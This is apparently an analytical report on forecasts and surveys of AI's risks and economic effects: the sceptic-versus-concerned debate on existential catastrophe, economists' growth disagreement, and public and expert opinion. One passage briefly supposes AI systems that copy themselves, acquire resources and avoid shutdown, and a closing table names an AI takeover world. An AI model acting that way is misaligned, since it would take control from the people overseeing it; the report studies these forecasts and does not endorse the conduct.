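At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

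Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception, which was that the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. That argument matches the sceptics' own main argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

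### What would change their minds?

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030, so that people could learn something well before 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on a few. For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's forecasts implied if it didn't.

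Rosenberg and colleagues scored the cruxes in two ways. "Value of information" measures how much one person can expect to learn from the answer, so an event that would terrify someone scores low if they are almost certain it won't happen. "Value of discrimination" measures how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they both know the answer.

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that the risk would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it didn't. But Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will almost completely agree, whether or not the growth happens. If the real dispute were mainly about what AI will be able to do in the next few years, the participants should have found a crux like this.

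They found nothing close to it. The best crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated its effect for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant and summarised it with the median pair, whom they called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Difference |
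|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, before knowing the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if METR doesn't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The organisers combined the two forecasts in the last row into a single chance of about 22.2%. Blake and Yael should then expect to differ in 2030 by 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a rise from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the crux closes 5.35% of the gap.

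If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They should expect their views to converge only because METR probably won't find the abilities, in which case Yael would worry less. Some sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, but gave METR only a 1% chance of finding the abilities.

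Simple arithmetic partly explains why even the best crux scores so low. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, or their estimate would already be higher. The year 2030 is also very early in a forecast that runs to 2100. Participants considered one crux at a time, so several surprises together might have a larger effect. These are good reasons to expect a low score, but none would prevent a crux like Alice and Bob's from scoring high.

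Many questions about AI's abilities had almost no value as cruxes. It made no difference to the median member of either group whether AI would write review articles for academic journals and top-ten phone apps by 2030, or whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year. Another question asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, which the median concerned participant gave a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. The proofs of 2026 are at least close to what the question described. But the median sceptic had said such a success would leave the risk at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant had said the risk would then be 20%, slightly lower than if it didn't happen. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, the most impressive AI results of the year have done little to bring the two groups' risk estimates closer.

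For each group, the most informative question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Learning the answer to the second question would not change the median sceptic's estimate and should widen the gap between the groups by about 10%. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views would not necessarily be a reason for the sceptic to do the same.

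### Is the dispute about capability, impact or response?

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The organisers defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that someone would develop it by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 90%. If we assume that only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures implies that the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives is about 23% for the concerned group and about 0.13% for the sceptics. This calculation is rough because the medians come from different questions, but on these figures, disagreement about capability explains none of the gap between the groups.

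The two groups agreed much less about what powerful AI would lead to. The organisers asked when AI would displace people as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The median sceptic therefore expected people to remain in charge for at least 350 years after powerful AI arrived.

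Some of the sceptics' reasons were still doubts about capability. They thought the last 5% of cognitive work might include many important tasks that still needed people, just as driverless cars had taken years to master rare situations. They expected robots to lag well behind software. Two of them thought there was a limit to how much AI could learn from text. So the groups agreed about capability only up to the level in the definition, and they probably disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond it.

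The sceptics also doubted that powerful AI would have much impact. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that someone would develop it by 2100 but nobody would use it widely, because of its cost or because people decided against it. The median concerned participant gave 4%. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, compared with 43% for the concerned group. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%.

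The sceptics also expected developers to notice dangerous behaviour early, make progress on alignment and build good, if imperfect, safeguards. Many doubted that AI systems would seek power at all. The sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places, but this explains only a small part of the gap between the groups. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant still gave a probability of 32% and the median sceptic 1%.

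Participants who agreed that AI's impact would be large could still disagree about whether that was a good sign. Of the 22, ten thought growth above 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no connection. Some reasoned that an economy can grow that fast only if people have learned to control very powerful AI. Others thought AI able to produce such growth could also do enormous harm. Both the concerned group and the sceptics had members on each side.

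Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups differ on four things: how soon AI will be far more able than people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult for them, and how well society will respond. Only the first is clearly about how quickly AI's capabilities will improve. The study can't show how much of the gap each explains. To find out, someone would have to ask the sceptics how high the risk would be if AI far beyond human ability arrived in, say, 2045. Their answer might be much higher than 0.12%.

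The groups' forecasts over a longer period suggest that it would be. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the median probabilities that AI will cause at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
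| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics were nearly as pessimistic as the concerned group about the next thousand years, but they expected the danger to come later and be spread over a much longer period. Nobody has shown that they can forecast the year 2900, and many participants admitted this, so the figures in the lower rows are better evidence of attitudes than of the actual risk. But they show that these sceptics weren't optimists about AI in general, and one of them called even a 1% risk high.

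The groups also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics thought it usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether that trust is a weakness. One said that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people with good forecasting records had heard this one and remained unconvinced. That is a reasonable argument for caution, though a good record on short-term political questions is weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

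### How good were the forecasts of 2022?

The short-term forecasts from the original tournament offer a partial test. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal by then at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. When the institute checked the tournament's forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

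The institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. Similarly, in the collaboration, participants' forecasts of AI's near-term abilities had little to do with how dangerous they thought it was.

Sceptics who think the risk is low because AI will take centuries to overtake us should be uneasy about having been ten years too slow in their forecast for a single contest. Those who rely on good safeguards have less reason to reconsider. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to learn more when most of the collaboration's questions close in 2030, but it leaves open how far a group that is right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

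### "About the AI, not about the economics"

Economists have a similar dispute. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to growth or productivity, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 30 points in a model built by Epoch AI. AI Frontiers calculates that estimates this far apart would differ by almost a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

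The economist Cunningham argued that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In a passage quoted by Karger and colleagues, he says forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and less about AI's current economic effects, how quickly it will spread, and how well its work can replace services people provide.

The estimates in his list make this plausible. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and reduce their labour costs by 27%. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year from a model in which machines can do all work within 20 years. Acemoglu could accept their model and deny that its assumption will come true.

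But the extreme figures in the list are different kinds of forecast. Korinek and Suh's 18% is conditional on machines becoming able to do everything. The 30% comes from Epoch AI's model with its standard settings, and the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he doesn't expect the US economy to grow that fast on average over the next ten years. Acemoglu was trying to predict what will happen. Comparing an estimate that assumes extremely capable AI with one that doesn't is bound to make capability look decisive.

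Even Acemoglu's 4.6% depends on economics as well as capability. He starts from research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, then assumes that it will be profitable to automate only 23% of those within ten years. The 23% depends partly on costs and how long firms take to adapt.

### How to separate the two disagreements

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim with the conditional forecasts in their survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took eight hours on average. The average economist gave slow AI progress by 2030 a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The economists' median forecast of yearly economic growth in 2025–2029 was 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid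 progress. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary of the results, in which respondents expected "major AI progress—but no dramatic break from economic trends".

To find out what drives the spread of forecasts, the researchers used variance, a standard measure of spread. It is the average squared distance from the mean. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters, whom we can call Ana and Ben:

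| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 8%, give or take 0.9 | 2%, give or take 0.6 |
| Ben | 10% | 6%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

Suppose we choose Ana or Ben at random, draw a scenario from that person's probabilities, and then draw a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. Repeating this many times gives a wide range of growth rates, for four reasons. Neither person knows how fast AI will progress. They assign different probabilities to rapid progress. Neither knows exactly how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. And their best guesses for each scenario differ.

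The method calculates how much of the total variance comes from each of these. For AI progress, Ana and Ben together expect growth of 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.2% otherwise, a difference of about 5.4 points. (Ana's 8% counts for more than Ben's 6% because she thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Ben does.) Their chances of rapid progress average 25%, and each of them is 15 points away from that average. Multiplying 0.15 by 5.4 gives about 0.8, and squaring this gives about 0.65. The total variance is about 6.05, so disagreement about AI progress makes up 11% of it.

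The table shows all four parts, for Ana and Ben and for the real economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029:

| Source of variance | Ana and Ben | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about AI progress | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between people about AI progress | 11% | 0.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between people about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |

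Ana and Ben disagree mostly about AI, as Cunningham would expect, but the economists disagree mostly about what a given level of AI would do to growth. That disagreement contributes about 50 times as much variance as their disagreement about which level will arrive.

The first two rows for the economists add up to about 5%, and people often quote this figure as capability's share of the dispute. But almost all of it is uncertainty that each economist has about AI progress, which would remain even if they all agreed with one another. Capability's share of the disagreement alone is 0.3 out of 16.4, or about 2%. (The crux that closes about 5% of the gap in the collaboration has nothing to do with this figure.)

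The largest part by far is each economist's own uncertainty about growth. Even when they assumed rapid AI progress, economists typically gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1.2% and a 10% chance that it would be above 5.5%. Without that assumption, the range was 1.0% to 4.0%. The two ranges overlap so much that an economist would learn little about growth from finding out how fast AI had progressed.

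Other forecasts show the same pattern. In economists' forecasts of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement about effects makes up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about AI progress makes up 0.2%. In AI experts' forecasts of the same measure, the figures are 61.7% and 0.7%.

The economists' written explanations show that those with similar views about AI progress still differed over how quickly firms would adopt it, how many new jobs would replace the old ones, and how governments would react. Many economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the same obstacles.

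### Does the result hold up?

Some of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues attribute to economics could be about AI. Each scenario combined progress in research, writing, programming and robotics. Two economists could both assume "rapid progress" while one imagined excellent robots and the other imagined brilliant software and clumsy robots. Their growth forecasts would then differ because they imagined different technology, but the method would count this as disagreement about the technology's effects. The researchers think the problem is small because the written explanations were fairly consistent. People who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

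The scenarios also have no upper limit. "Rapid progress" covers both AI that only just outperforms people at most tasks in 2030 and the superintelligence of *AI 2027*. People who disagree about which is coming could give the scenario the same probability but forecast very different growth. This problem is more serious for 2050 than for 2030, because the scenarios describe only what AI can do by 2030. Two people could agree completely about 2030 but imagine very different technology 20 years later, and the method would treat this as a disagreement about economics too.

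The researchers also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, since they hadn't asked for a full range of forecasts in each. Yet the economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was. A quarter gave it a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that separating the two scenarios would raise capability's share of the total variance from 0.3% to perhaps 2%, which is still much less than the share for disagreement about effects.

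A more basic limitation is that the share attributed to disagreement about AI progress depends on the square of the difference that rapid progress makes to growth. Ana and Ben expect a difference of more than five percentage points, whereas the economists expect only about one. If economists think AI progress will barely change growth, even strong disagreement about AI progress can't explain much of the spread in their growth forecasts. Rapid progress would have to raise growth by about seven points for the two kinds of disagreement to contribute equally, with everything else the same.

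People who expect explosive growth think it could do that and more, so Cunningham may be right about them. If everyone agreed that AI able to replace all workers would raise growth to 20% a year, their growth forecasts would depend almost entirely on whether they expected such AI. The survey included few people with views like this, and the researchers capped growth forecasts at 10% when calculating variance so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. They also suspect that showing respondents charts of past growth encouraged conventional answers.

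But the AI experts in the survey didn't expect explosive growth either. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 5.3%, compared with 3.5% for economists. So the two groups disagree about what rapid progress would do, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the 30% in Epoch AI's model.

A comparison with another survey gives the result some independent support. In February 2026, respondents in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than people in this survey had. If economic forecasts depended mainly on AI forecasts, the panel's economic forecasts should also have been noticeably different, but Karger and colleagues found little difference.

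After these checks, the main finding still holds for economists' forecasts of the next few years, though the 0.3% is too precise to take literally. The finding for 2050 is weaker. The survey barely tests whether Cunningham's claim holds among people who expect AI to transform the economy.

### Bigger effects, not better ones

Both studies suggest that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do than about whether it will arrive, but the studies covered different effects. The collaboration was about a terrible outcome, so its participants disagreed partly about whether AI would do harm. The economists disagreed about the size of economic changes. In terms of this report's two opening questions, Karger and colleagues compared two sources of disagreement about impact and didn't measure disagreement about net effect.

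If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. In that scenario, the economists also expect the typical household to earn about $100,000 a year after inflation, compared with about $92,000 if progress is slow. Whether to welcome this future depends on the reader's values, as it does with their forecasts of growth and wealth.

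The survey's closest measure of whether life would be better was a forecast of average life satisfaction in the United States, which was 6.72 out of 10 in 2024. For 2050, the median economist forecast 6.7 if AI progress is slow and 6.5 if it is rapid, while the median superforecaster forecast 7.0 in every scenario. The survey also recorded which policies people support, but a person can favour retraining for displaced workers whether they expect AI to do more good or more harm.

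## Do people who expect larger effects also expect better ones?

Marc Andreessen expects AI's effects to be enormous and good, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to be enormous and terrible. People often become well known because their views are extreme, so these examples are a poor guide to how common each combination is. To find out, a survey has to ask the same people both how large and how beneficial they expect AI's effects to be, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did in April and May 2026.

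### The panel's two answers

One question asked how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by the end of 2040. The other asked whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive or negative. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these results:

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Expect a positive effect on the US, 2026 |
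|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 42.0% |

The average levels cover only people who answered in both years.

Comparing the public with either experts or superforecasters suggests that people who expect larger effects also expect better ones, but comparing experts with superforecasters doesn't. The public expected the smallest impact and was the least hopeful. The experts expected the largest impact, but the share of them who expected a positive effect was 12 points lower than among superforecasters.

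The exception depends on a small difference in expected impact. If we take the logarithmic scale literally, the experts' average level corresponds to about 1.5 times as much impact as the superforecasters' and about 6.5 times as much as the public's.

Ranking the groups by the capabilities they expect also changes their order. The panel forecast when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. On this measure, the faster a group expected progress to be, the more hopeful it was. But there are only six ways to rank three groups, so two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

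In 2026, all three groups expected more impact from AI than they had in 2025, but many individuals expected less. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest changed it by one level or less. The level superforecasters favoured most changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", the level of electricity. The average expert gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10, up from 32% in 2025.

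Most experts on the panel (72.7%) expected AI to make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Since 57.5% also expected AI to be good for the country overall, at least a quarter of the experts must have expected it to be good on balance but bad for relationships (57.5 + 68.4 − 100 = 25.9).

### What group averages can't show

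The institute's summary doesn't report whether the experts who expected the largest impact were also the hopeful ones. The averages fit either answer. Imagine ten experts, six of whom expect a positive effect:

| | Average level among the six hopeful experts | Average level among the other four | Average for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger effects go with better ones | 8.5 | 7.4 | 8.06 |
| Larger effects go with worse ones | 7.5 | 8.9 | 8.06 |

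Both imaginary groups expect effects as large, on average, as the real experts do, and have roughly the same share of optimists. In the first group, the optimists are people like Andreessen. In the second, they are more like Narayanan and Kapoor, and the people who expect the most change are afraid of it.

The institute could settle this for its own panel by publishing the average forecast of impact separately for people who expected a good effect and people who didn't. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat their recurring questions every year, so a 2027 survey could also show whether people who raised their forecasts of impact became more hopeful. Comparing 2025 with 2026 can't show this, because the first survey asked about the size of the effect but not whether it would be good.

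### Experts and the public in other surveys

Several other surveys have measured whether people expect AI's effects to be good, and specialists were more hopeful than the public in all of them. In a 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an essay on how to interpret such polls, attributes the same figures for jobs to the 2026 Stanford AI Index, so the index's figures probably come from Pew and aren't separate evidence.

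*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (November 2026) surveyed people who work on AI and language technology, as well as the public, and found both groups less hopeful than the people Pew surveyed. There was no area of life in which most people in either group expected AI to bring an overall benefit.

Pew's newest survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), covered only the public. Among the 5,119 American adults surveyed in February, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next twenty years, 40% expected a negative one, 31% expected the effect to be equally positive and negative, and 13% weren't sure.

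| Survey | Specialists who expect a good effect | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 report | 56% | 17% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Not surveyed | 16% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, April–May 2026 | 57.5% | 42.0% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, November 2026 | 33% | 10% |

The members of the public on the panel are much more hopeful than those in other surveys. The answer options may explain part of the difference, since 44% of Pew's respondents chose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", but they probably don't explain all of it. For Pew's positive share to reach 42%, about 59% of those respondents would have to lean towards a positive effect, whereas only 29% of the people who took a side chose "positive".

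The members of the public on the panel may also be more interested in AI than most people, since they were willing to take part. They joined through an online research platform, and in the first surveys they typically spent 29 minutes on each set of forecasts, for $8.

None of the Pew questions above measures how large an effect people expect. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Some of the 63% may fear a transformation, but others may think companies are releasing products before they work.

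The Pew surveys show that people can use AI more without becoming more hopeful about its effects. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the question changed slightly, while the share who expected a good effect stayed almost the same. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but the youngest adults are the most pessimistic, with 48% of those under 30 expecting a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

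### Optimists who take extinction seriously

The largest survey of AI researchers held capability fixed. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* gives the averages:

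| Long-run effect on humanity | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 23% |
| On balance good | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% |

Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, meaning extinction or something similarly bad. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33). Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

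These people thought very capable AI could plausibly lead to either extreme. Assuming rapid progress, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel similarly forecast both longer lives and a higher risk of catastrophe.

Surveys of AI researchers from different years offer weak evidence on whether the two answers move together over time. In 2019, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median researcher gave a 10% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" and 2% to extinction. In 2023 the median figures were 15% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". Researchers also came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, giving it a 50% chance by 2060 in a 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues and by 2047 in the 2023 one. So they expected powerful AI earlier and were slightly gloomier about it. But the 2019 survey was a separate project, different people answered each time, and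 much else happened in those years, including the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers.

The organisers of the 2023 survey ran it again in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### The affect heuristic

The size of AI's effects has no necessary connection to whether they are good. A more powerful technology can usually do more good and more harm, so someone who comes to think AI is more powerful has a reason to expect more of both. Their estimate of its net benefit rises only if they expect the good to increase more than the harm.

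In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic studied how people rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities. The more beneficial people considered something, the less risky they tended to rate it, and this link was strongest when they had a strong overall feeling about it. In the real world, risk and benefit often go together, partly because people put up with a dangerous technology only if it is very useful.

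This suggested that people use their feelings about nuclear power as a shortcut for estimating both its risks and its benefits, without quite noticing that they do. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling of liking or disliking.

In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested the idea by giving people short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Some texts said only whether the benefits were high or low, and others described only the risks. Reading that a technology had large benefits tended to make people judge its risks lower, and reading that its risks were low tended to make them judge its benefits higher. In a separate experiment, the link between judged risk and judged benefit was stronger when people had to answer quickly, as you would expect if they relied on a feeling instead of working through the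 details.

The first result could be rational, since someone who learns that a technology is very useful might guess that competent people run it and have made it safe. But the time pressure result is harder to explain that way.

### Does it apply to AI?

People's opinions of AI show the same link between risk and benefit. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people rated 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. The correlation between the statements' average risk and average benefit ratings was −0.52, where −1 means that one always falls as the other rises and 0 means there is no linear relationship. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) found correlations of −0.50 among Chinese participants and −0.34 among Germans, though the German figure narrowly missed statistical significance.

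*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit among experts as well as the public, and suggests that people adjust the two judgements to avoid the discomfort of mixed feelings. In both groups, perceived benefits influenced how people valued AI overall more than perceived risks did. Perceived risks had less influence on experts than on the public, perhaps because experts were more familiar with the technology.

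These correlations can't show that feelings are responsible. Several of them compare topics, and some uses of AI are both more dangerous and less useful than others. An unemotional person would probably rate AI that identifies tumours as useful and fairly safe, and AI that decides to launch nuclear missiles as neither useful nor safe. None of the three studies repeated the decisive step in Finucane's experiment, which was to change what people knew about the benefits and see whether their view of the risks changed too.

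*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* also has a result that is more directly about size. Participants thought developments they disliked were about as likely as ones they liked. Their ratings of likelihood had no significant relationship with risk, benefit or overall value, and the correlation with overall value was only 0.05. Likelihood isn't the same as size, and the study compared statements rather than people. But if a general feeling about AI strongly shaped what people expect from it, the developments they liked might also have seemed more likely to them.

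The affect heuristic may make people who like AI underestimate its risks without making them expect it to be more powerful. Disliking AI could lead people to rate it either low or high on the Technological Richter Scale. One person might enjoy thinking of it as a useless fad, while another might find stories of a machine takeover especially easy to believe.

### Information, profession and money

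The information people get could also link the two answers, even if feelings played no part. Someone who mostly follows AI companies' announcements will hear that the technology is powerful and wonderful, while a reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will hear that it is powerful and deadly. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about the field of AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. It treats their unfamiliarity as a likely cause. But worry could also affect how much people know, because those who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

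Profession might also matter, because people who think a technology is important and good are more likely to build a career in it, and working on it every day may strengthen both beliefs. This could help explain why specialists are more hopeful than the public. Among specialists, though, Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. The forecasts were about AI's progress and the size of its effects, so the four groups could still disagree about whether those effects will be good.

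Critics of the industry often point out that AI companies' staff have a financial reason to believe that AI's effects will be both large and good. A company benefits if investors believe its product will be enormous and customers and governments believe it will be good. If this incentive strongly affected forecasts, people in industry should expect more progress than academics do, but in the panel they mostly didn't. The most hopeful group was the superforecasters, who earned that label by predicting geopolitical events, not by working in AI. Money may still affect what executives say in public, where investors are listening, more than it affects specialists' answers to a survey that offers prizes for accuracy.

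### How to ask both questions

Many surveys make it hard to separate how large people expect AI's effects to be from how good they expect them to be. In the panel's survey, the phrase "net impact" was ambiguous, and one question covered human society by the end of 2040 while the other covered the United States over the next twenty years. Someone could expect AI to change the world enormously by 2040 and to benefit the United States while harming other countries.

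The scale in the researchers' survey runs from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", so it measures the size and direction of expected effects together. A person who expects AI to make little difference and a person who expects it to cure cancer and destroy democracy might both choose "more or less neutral". Pew's answer option "equally positive and negative" has the same ambiguity.

In *VET*, Morris (2026) separates opinions about AI into valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast things will change). Trajectory covers technical progress, adoption and impact, which may proceed at different speeds. People who think AI works well usually expect rapid change, but Morris notes that those who see AI as a normal technology are an exception. A survey that combined effectiveness and trajectory in one question would misrepresent their views.

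A better questionnaire could ask the same people these questions:

1. How likely is it that by 2045 AI will be able to do almost all office work at least as well as the people who do it today, and at no greater cost?
2. Suppose that happens. How much will AI have changed life in the United States by 2045, whether for better or for worse?
3. Under the same assumption, how large will the benefits be?
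4. How large will the harms be?
5. Compared with a United States in which AI had stopped improving in 2026, will life be better or worse overall?

The second question needs answers that describe only size, such as "about as much as smartphones did" and "about as much as electricity did". The fifth should offer "large benefits and harms that roughly cancel out" and "little effect either way" as separate answers, as well as "not sure". Asking the last three questions again, but assuming AI doesn't become so capable, would show what people expect from weaker systems.

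GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for an older survey of global risks, used part of this method. It asked how likely each risk was and then how large the negative impact would be if it happened. The second question stops people from rating an event as harmless just because they don't expect it. But it also assumes that the impact would be negative, which is reasonable for an earthquake but would rule out the view that AI's impact would be positive.

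Survey questions should also specify whether they are about the respondent's own life or society. In Pew's 2026 survey, 23% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally, compared with 16% for society, and fewer expected harm to themselves than to society. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that opinion turns sharply negative when people think about AI in society rather than in their own lives.

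Questions that sound nearly the same can get very different answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs, which may have made people think of more obstacles. Randomly assigning different wordings, as this survey did, at least shows how large such effects are.

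The survey should also vary the order of its questions. If people judge AI partly by how they feel about it, a question about its harms could lower their answer to the next question about its benefits. Half of the respondents could answer the questions about benefits first, and the other half the questions about harms. A further group could read a short text about AI's medical benefits before answering, which would repeat Finucane's experiment with AI as the subject. If this group expected smaller harms than the others, that would be evidence for the affect heuristic. The text would cover only what existing systems have done for patients, so if the group also expected AI to become more capable, that would suggest that hope can raise people's expectations of AI's power.

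## What do the two disagreements mean for policy?

Aaronson and Barak ended their essay on five possible worlds with a short account of what regulation could achieve in each:

| World | What regulation could achieve |
|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Little of importance |
| Futurama and AI-Dystopia | It could keep AI's uses mostly good and stop a few companies or governments from gaining too much power, so that Futurama doesn't turn into AI-Dystopia |
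| Singularia | Nothing, except perhaps to bring the benefits sooner |
| Paperclipalypse | Probably nothing, short of a worldwide ban backed by military force |

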